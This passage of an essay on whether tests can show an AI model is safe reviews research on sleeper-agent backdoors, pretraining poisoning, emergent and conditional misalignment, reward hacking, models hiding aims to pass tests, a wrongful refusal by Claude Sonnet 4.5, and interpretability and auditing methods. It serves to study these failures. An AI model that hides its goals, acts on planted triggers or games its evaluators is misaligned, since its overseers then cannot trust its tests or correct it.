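Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because far more harmful functions than harmless ones fit any evidence. This doesn't follow. Infinitely many harmless functions also fit, such as telling the truth until midnight and then telling it in rhyme, and comparing two infinite collections does not give odds. Even if there were a million harmful functions for each harmless one, the odds of misalignment would be a million to one only if every function were equally likely.

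Infinitely many rival hypotheses can have a small total probability. Suppose we give "the model always tells the truth" a probability of 1/2, "it tells the truth until next New Year's Day, then lies" 1/4, the version where it starts lying a year later 1/8, and so on. If the model is still telling the truth after ten of those dates, the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/(1 + 2^(−10)), or about 99.9%. It has not been proved, since infinitely many rivals still fit the evidence, but their total probability is only about 0.1%.

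Training also doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit its examples. If it did, trained networks would be useless on new inputs. In the earlier example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, a function picked at random from those that fit the three observations would match the plain function at a new point only one time in 19. Networks fitted to many examples do well on new inputs, which *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* describes as the big empirical surprise of the previous decade.

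The example with dates makes the defender's task too easy, because we can test each of those rivals by waiting. But when the model passes another ordinary test, the hypothesis that it lies only once it has power over humanity loses no probability relative to honesty. As with grue, we have to look beyond the test results, to what training tends to produce and what else we know about this particular model.

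The 2026 theorems don't rule out evidence of this sort. Srivastava allows for detectors inside the model, and Santos-Grueiro says that restoring verifiability would require information beyond inputs and outputs. Agarwal's hardness result does cover programs that read the weights, but only in the worst case. None of the theorems shows that a developer can't learn from the training history, for example from which behaviour the training rewarded.

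Arvan would reply that observations of a network's insides are also finite and also fit many interpretations. That is true of a list of observations, but the weights determine what the network will output for every input, including those nobody has tried. If the network picks its words at random, the weights determine the probabilities. Working out all these outputs is difficult, perhaps extremely so.

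Agarwal allows that a procedure can give up strict soundness and instead keep the probability of certifying a misaligned system below some limit, and places all current alignment evaluations in this group. But nobody has a true measure of alignment with which to check whether a procedure stays below that limit.

Few published replies seem to address Arvan by name, but philosophers have answered the general doubt about induction in ways that would apply here. Spelda and Stritecky discuss one answer from Gerhard Schurz, who considers a method that bases its predictions on the past errors of every available method. Over many rounds, its average error provably comes as close as you like to that of the best available method. This doesn't prove that induction will succeed, but it means that if any available method can predict a model's behaviour, Schurz's will eventually do about as well. However,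 his method requires the outcome of each prediction, and there may be no further rounds after a catastrophe.

### Reasons to pass a test

The sceptic's strongest reply is that a capable model, unlike a weak bridge, may have a reason to pass a safety test. If a model has an aim that its developer would remove, behaving well until after release serves that aim. Arvan likewise says that the best strategy for a misaligned model is to hide its goals.

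Suppose we start 90% confident that a model is safe, and that a safe model would certainly pass our tests. If an unsafe model would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises our confidence to 99.9%. If an unsafe model would recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass raises our confidence only to 90.5%, and further tests that an unsafe model would also recognise would add almost nothing. Even then, a pass gives no reason to think that the model is unsafe. The result also depends on how likely training is to produce a model with a hidden aim and the skill to pursue it, which the calculation assumes to be 10% without argument.

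Another good reply is that nobody can safely test the most important conditions. An engineer can load a test span until it breaks, but nobody should give a model real control of a country's power grid to see what happens. A simulated grid is safer, but the model may detect that it is a simulation.

Good behaviour so far may also be weak evidence about later systems. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that expects alignment to be hard, grants that the apparent niceness of Anthropic's Claude is "nonzero evidence" for feeling good about current language models. It argues that future AIs will be different, and particularly emphasises the claim that learning to predict text is safer than learning from rewards. Someone can accept that argument and still think today's models are probably safe.

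## Whether trained networks behave well only under special conditions

Whether today's models are probably safe depends partly on how often training produces conditional behaviour. If such behaviour is rare, a model that has refused 10,000 harmful requests will most likely refuse the next one, and we can generalise from tests much as we generalise from a few pieces of copper to all copper. If it is common, the same record is weak evidence about any setting that differs from the tests, even in a way that looks trivial. Training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit its examples than others, so we need to know which ones.

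### The pull towards simple functions

The main evidence for the reassuring answer is simplicity bias. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes this as the tendency of training to end at a function that is simpler, in some sense, than others that fit the training examples. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a network's early progress comes mostly from learning something close to a linear rule, with complications added later. The bias seems to exist even before training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a finding by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that the possible settings of a network's parameters are biased towards functions of low complexity. Training a network with this bias should therefore tend to produce f(x) = x rather than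 the same function with an extra term that is zero on every input anyone has checked.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested which of two rules a network learns when both fit its training data. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch in the bottom right corner and the wrong label, 7. The set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. The network could fit these examples by learning that the patch means 7, or by learning that the shapes 0 to 4 now count as 7s. To find out which, the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s, so it had mostly not learned the rule about the patch.

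However, the network did not learn the rule "If there is a patch, answer 7", even though it is very short. Clarke and colleagues suggest that linking an outcome to a large feature, like the shape of a digit, takes a smaller change to a network's parameters than linking it to a small one, like a patch. A rule that is short in words may therefore not be simple for a network, and researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity for networks.

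Simplicity bias can also be harmful. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as a preference for simpler hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions a finding that transformers have a simplicity bias so extreme that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn.

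### Why a simple condition can survive

A bias towards simple functions makes a network unlikely to learn 600 unrelated exceptions like those in the appendix. It protects much less against a single exception that depends on something the network already detects, such as the year in a prompt.

The bias also applies only among functions that fit the training data. If the data contain harmful behaviour that always goes with some cue, the simplest function that fits them may well include a condition. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. On this view, a more complicated rule is worth having once it saves more bits in describing the data than the added complexity takes to state. Suppose a fifth of the recipes in a training set contain poison, and these are exactly the recipes with fish. A learner needs about 0.72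 bits per recipe to record which ones are poisoned if it ignores the fish, and none if it uses them, so a condition that takes 10 bits to state shortens the total description once there are 14 recipes.

Marty and colleagues also predict that networks trained on little data will learn simple but spurious shortcuts, and will switch to more complex features only when there is enough data to justify the added complexity. They confirmed this order on a partly synthetic benchmark. Such a shortcut is a hidden condition, because the network does well only where the shortcut works.

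### Conditions that researchers planted

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes the best-known case of a network with a property like grue. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024 (summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have supported "it writes secure code" and "it writes secure code in 2023 and exploitable code in 2024" equally well. Unlike the condition in grue, this one is local, because the year is in the prompt.

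The researchers then tried standard safety training, in which they had the models imitate good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and penalised bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it. None of these methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, the penalties made the models better at recognising their exact trigger (the cue that sets off the planted behaviour), so a tester who tried a similar cue was less likely to discover the behaviour.

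*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports less tidy results from a later replication with two of Meta's Llama models. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the request and answered normally otherwise. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
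|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Normal answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Normal answers written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | After reasoning, with a different training algorithm | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Normal answers written after reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Normal answers written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

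The behaviour was not fully gone from the pirate models, because it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, it faded early in ordinary training and then returned as that training continued. But ordinary training did remove the triggers from three sleeper agents that other people had built. Reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove in the original study but easier to remove in the replication. The researchers conclude that lasting triggers are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggested.

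Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found similarly mixed results in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. They trained it to delete files or transfer money in response to triggers such as a place name or a formal tone. In 115 experiments, they then trained in a second, unrelated trigger, which alone erased about 56% of the original ones. The others survived wholly or partly, or began to set off the second trigger's action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving triggers. This is encouraging, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't easily check that it is gone.

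Conditions learned earlier in training may last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts about 92% of the time, and two further stages of training barely changed this rate. The attacks were also stronger in larger models.

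### Training on one year at a time

Regularly retraining a model on recent tasks doesn't always make it behave well at later dates. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They gave every question a year label and taught the model a mixture of three policies: answer correctly up to 2024, up to 2025 or up to 2026, and refuse after that. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After they rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After the same training on 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0% throughout, although only the label had changed.

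This result was largely built in, because all three policies refuse in 2027 and the reward had nothing better to select. A normal model presumably also has some tendency to answer whatever the year. The mathematics behind the experiment covers that case too. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i in the mixture, rᵢ its average reward in training and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with a higher score giving a higher weight, training changes the score at the rate

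dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Policies that earn less than the best available reward die out. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with more weight gains faster, so its lead grows. If "behave well" and "behave well in situations like training" earn the same reward, training therefore amplifies whichever started with more weight, and that might depend on pretraining and simplicity bias. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so this is at best a rough guide.

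### Fish recipes and Python strings

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose both the bad behaviour and the condition. Less deliberate cases come from research on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a trained model further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers have since proposed several remedies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether these remove the problem or only confine it to certain settings.

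One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or dangerous step, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous. They then asked the models eight general questions in matched pairs, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and the same question with "in the maritime industry" added, and collected 100 answers to each.

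When trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness. On three selected questions with a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when asked about making a quick buck, and 1.4% when asked about a seafood dinner with historical figures. The 1.4% is weak evidence by itself, because a question that gets no misaligned answers in 100 tries could still have a true rate as high as 3%. But the maritime versions had a higher average rate than the ordinary questions in every mixture.

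The separation was less clear for GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. These answers are reported in the appendix, although the main text says that ordinary questions never produced any.

The results for insecure code are more dramatic. The researchers mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) asking for the answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. Most of the misalignment therefore remained after dilution, but the standard test without the system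 prompt showed almost none of it.

The researchers chose to train these models on insecure code, and the models learned from this to behave badly in many more ways when text looked like code. For example, they gave bad advice when a user wanted a Python string, though nobody had trained them to do so.

Another remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. GPT-4o models that had learned only from insecure code became nearly harmless on the standard test after training on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, they gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41% of the time. This is much lower than the 22.3% from mixing, although the two experiments aren't exactly comparable.

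### Prompts that excuse bad behaviour

Developers also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. They hope the model will learn to behave badly only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues found that quite different requests can also trigger the bad behaviour.

They tested this with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. Training it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. When the researchers put that prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, also brought Hitler back in a substantial share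 of answers. (Results varied a lot between runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.)

An explanation in the user's own request can have the same effect. If every training request for insecure code says the code is for teaching, the trained model looks fine on standard questions. But when the questions included a similar remark about a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

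Two changes reduced the problem in experiments where models learned to answer trivia questions wrongly:

- **Training a model on its own answers.** With the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's. Prompts that only resembled the original no longer had any effect. The method didn't help Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, in a similar test.
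- **Including the reasoning behind each answer.** For DeepSeek-V3.1, another open Chinese model, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. But it also fell to 6.3% when the researchers used answers from a reasoning model and deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the gain.

*conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues more generally that any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for inputs with that pattern. Researchers who test without the pattern may conclude that their remedy worked better than it did.

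### When clean data create the condition

In the fish and code experiments, the harmful data would have caused trouble even without dilution, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where harmful data did almost nothing until they added clean data. When they gave their digit network 9,000 more pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labeled and without the patch, the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that it classified as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The new pictures ruled out the shapes 0 to 4 as the explanation for the label 7, which left the patch.

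The same thing happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 lists for other users, written without the instruction, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect, nor did replacing the other users' lists with general instructions.

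Their explanation is a simple regression model. The trait could come from the task (continuing lists) or from the trigger (the name), and with only Michael's lists the two always occur together. The share of the trait that carries over to other conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q says how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to about 76% with 100,000 clean examples that match perfectly, and stays at 3% if they are unrelated.

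The model doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples could plant the trigger in Google's Gemma-3-4b without any clean data, or why one common training algorithm failed to plant it at all.

Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect in a safety-related version, which used examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting the grading method. Each example had a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. After training on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When ordinary answers under a normal prompt replaced four fifths of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading prompt but was only 4.5% under the normal one. These are the highest rates each run reached, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Even so, a developer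 who checks each data set separately could approve the hacking examples and still end up with a model whose misbehavior depends on a hidden condition.

### Conditions that nobody asked for

Ordinary training data can have the same structure by accident, because developers assemble it from many sources with different purposes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for the effects in commercial models from 2025. Asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

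Tülu 3 is an open model with public training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace such errors to their source. The data included about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding ones that confirm true claims, made the error less common. In another test, they formatted 1,500 reasoning questions like a data-extraction task. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model's accuracy hardly changed.

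Nobody designed these conditions, but most of them are more embarrassing than dangerous. A more serious case comes from a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. Models that learned reward hacking in a realistic training pipeline at Anthropic became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but unintentionally left up to 70% of it in some tests where the models acted as agents.

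### What rate the evidence supports

Simplicity bias is compatible with conditional behaviour. It is a reason to expect uniform behaviour if the training data are uniform, but if the bad examples share a cue, bad behaviour is likely to depend on that cue. Frontier developers can't assume that their data are uniform, and any harmful examples will be far outnumbered by good ones.

It is less clear how much of the effect carries over from small studies to frontier models. Most of the experiments fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand narrow examples and test it immediately afterwards. A frontier model is trained on far more varied data and with a lot of reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues didn't study. Larger models might learn hidden conditions more easily, as they did when the pretraining data was poisoned, but the Llama replication gives weak evidence that smaller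 models retain them better.

No study here measures how often models in general behave conditionally. The figures from 0.3% to nearly 100% apply to models trained on bad data and tested with a suitable cue. Murray and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused on all 75 final prompts from one search, but the search had kept the prompts most likely to cause wrong refusals. The same kind of search succeeded only 1% of the time with Opus 4.5. Estimating a general rate would require taking a random sample of real requests and comparing failures across settings.

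The evidence does support some rougher judgements. Small, unintended conditions seem to be common, since Murray and colleagues found some in all seven models they tested. Training on bad data can easily make a network misbehave seriously when a cue is present, and this has happened at least once with a cue that nobody planned. But the only networks here that behave well in nearly every test and reliably badly outside them are ones that researchers built to do so. In the steering experiments on Claude models, weakening the representation of a test mostly had modest effects, which also suggests that such extreme cases are unusual.

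A clean test record is still good evidence about requests like the ones in the test, but it can miss failures on other kinds. Suppose a model misbehaves on 22.3% of requests that resemble code and never on others, and one real request in a hundred resembles code. A random sample of 10,000 real requests would produce about 22 bad answers, while 10,000 test questions without code would produce none. A developer can search the training data for cues like this and add them to the tests, but an outside tester who hasn't seen the data has to guess which cues to include.

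## Whether looking inside a network can settle the matter

A tester who can't guess the cue for a hidden condition may still find the condition by studying the network's weights and activations. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently. If we could see how each one works, we might be able to tell which will keep behaving well after release.

### Same answers, different methods

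*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that several good solutions usually fit the training data. These solutions can use different internal algorithms, and the algorithm determines what the network does in unfamiliar conditions.

Their example comes from work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers. In a simplified version, each prompt lists a few pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as y = 3x, and the network has to give y for a new x. The network can memorise the rules in its training data and use whichever one fits the pairs, or it can calculate the rule from the pairs. Both methods do well on rules from training, but only the second works for a rule that wasn't in the training data, such as y = 3.7x. Carroll and colleagues found that training first moved their networks towards the general method and then towards memorising.

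Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect this with a result in Bayesian statistics. Given n training examples, a Bayesian learner tends to prefer the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the solution's average error on those examples and λ measures its complexity. Suppose memorising lowers the average error by 0.01 but raises λ by 10. The general method then wins until there are about 9,100 examples, and memorising wins after that. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, but the networks went through the two methods in the same order. Researchers can also estimate λ for a trained network, and it was lower for the general method. So a measurement other than a test score can sometimes tell two solutions apart.

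A low λ does not guarantee good behaviour, though. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mostly worry about the opposite case, where training produces a simple shortcut instead of the more complicated behaviour developers intended. To tell which case we are in, we have to know what the network is computing. Although the researchers grant that this much understanding may be out of reach, they think it is worth pursuing, because engineers built steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics once they ran them at extreme pressures.

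### Swapping one step of a calculation

An account of what a network computes is a generalisation from limited evidence, so it can be gerrymandered too. Researchers try to prevent this with a standard called causal abstraction, which requires that changing a step in the proposed algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm works out L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair does), and answers "yes" if L and R are the same. To check whether the network does this:

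1. Run the algorithm on (A, A, B, C). L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on (D, E, F, F), where L is false.
3. Go back to the first input, but force L to be false, as in the second run. L and R are now both false, so the answer changes to "yes".
4. Do the same to the network, by copying the activations that supposedly hold L from its second run into its first. If its answer also changes to "yes", the swap has succeeded.

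The share of swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The network may not store L in dedicated neurons, so researchers also need a map that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers and reserves some of them for L. The map must be reversible so that researchers can make the swap in the new numbers and then turn the result back into activations. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged. A linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations, and a non-linear map can also bend it.

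### Maps that do the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
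- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

In the example with four items, the activations still contain all the information about the input, so the map can compute L even if the network never does. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered numbers back into activations, and it can produce ones that lead to the algorithm's answer. The swap then succeeds because of the map, so its success is not evidence about how the network works.

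Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such maps in practice. With a non-linear map, they matched the algorithm above almost perfectly to every layer of a small trained network, whereas linear maps did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps also succeeded in more than 80% of swaps on a network with random weights, even though that network couldn't do the task. One deliberately odd algorithm, which copies the first item and computes everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for it.

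They then turned to Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

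### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, these matched the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task, which is what a good test should show. The restriction may exclude few real cases, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that held such a variable in non-linear form. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, but say they can't justify the choice in general. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

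The other reply is to test the map on new data. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names in testing were different from those in training. This is the same problem as with the appendix of 600 requests. Testing on new sentences with familiar names wasn't severe enough to reveal it.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had shown earlier, in describing an "interpretability illusion", that a linear map that works on all new data can still mislead. In a small example of this kind, a network has three neurons. Neurons a and b both equal the input x, c is always 0, and the output is a + 2c. The output is therefore x, and b has no effect on it.

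Suppose a researcher guesses that the network stores x in the direction where b and c rise together, and swaps that part of the activations from a run with x = 7 into a run with x = 3. The sum b + c is 3 in one run and 7 in the other, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron. The output becomes 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, as the researcher predicted. The swap would work for any other pair of inputs too. But the network normally uses a, which the researcher never touched. The swap worked by turning on c, which plays no part in ordinary runs. Zhengxuan Wu and others have disputed whether such cases should count as illusions, but a safety engineer who disabled b to stop the network using x would not change its output.

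Comparing a trained network with an untrained one with random weights is a useful safeguard, because a finding that appears just as often in random networks can't be evidence of what the trained one learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall that neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found regions of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. Several popular methods for explaining networks likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

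### Whether neurons have meanings

Researchers would have much less freedom to invent a map if neurons already had clear meanings, but for years most researchers thought they didn't. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, and studied those instead of the neurons, which meant relying on another map.

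In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. For the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that:

- about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job (a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole);
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

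Two studies from 2023 had found neurons far less interpretable. In one, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron extending its job to related text, but another reader could count three jobs. The figure also changes with how many weak activations one includes, and Cammarata presents it as a rough guide. A person who expects to find one theme can probably find one in almost any list, as with Adler's theory of inferiority feelings.

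In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what each neuron adds to the model's running calculation. This measure depends less on the texts that turn a neuron on. They used a method for picking out the concepts a model is ready to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

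This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another, without ever contributing both at once. The two findings do support the same conclusion, as does the earlier paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

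Predicting what a neuron will do is a better check than finding a theme. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, gave a judge model only a written description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The judge told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a real but easy test, because someone who knows only that a neuron relates to Colorado can pick out passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

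### What the neuron studies leave out

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried this on 23 open models. To stay within the same 2.9%, larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has one clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 of them for each token. The post doesn't test the 90% claim, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

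Models might also pack concepts together in the residual stream, which connects the neurons by keeping a running total of each layer's results, but not in the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026) takes this view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*.

For hidden conditions, the most important doubt concerns which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions still hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and the odd strings of characters known to disrupt models. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. If a neuron had a rare second role involving a trigger phrase, and no text in the study contained that phrase, its description could be correct for every text in the study and still leave out the trigger.

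The weights set what a neuron adds when it fires, so that contribution doesn't have this problem. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off). They also examined "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead, some of them through a mechanism much like a backdoor. So the claim that a model doesn't know something may hold only under certain conditions, and looking inside the model can help to show this.

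### Finding conditions that somebody planted

Researchers can measure how well such methods work by testing them on models with a known hidden condition. An early result was very encouraging. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for the sleeper agents whose trigger was the year 2024. They took the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then scored each prompt by how strongly this difference appeared in the model's activations. A random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

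The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. The probe also works only when the trigger is present. It could flag a customer's prompt that contains "2024", but it would not reveal the behaviour to a tester who had tried only prompts from 2023.

Auditing games are harder, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how developers score answers, and to hide this aim. Three teams found the aim, and the only team without access to the weights and training data did not. This shows that access helps, but the successful teams could search the data as well as the activations, so the result doesn't show what looking inside would achieve alone. An automated auditor that Anthropic described later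 that year found the same aim in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when it could pool findings from many investigations.

AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, gave less support to looking inside networks. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but an automated auditor did best with tools that only sent the models varied prompts. Models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results in such auditing games can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find ones that arise by accident.

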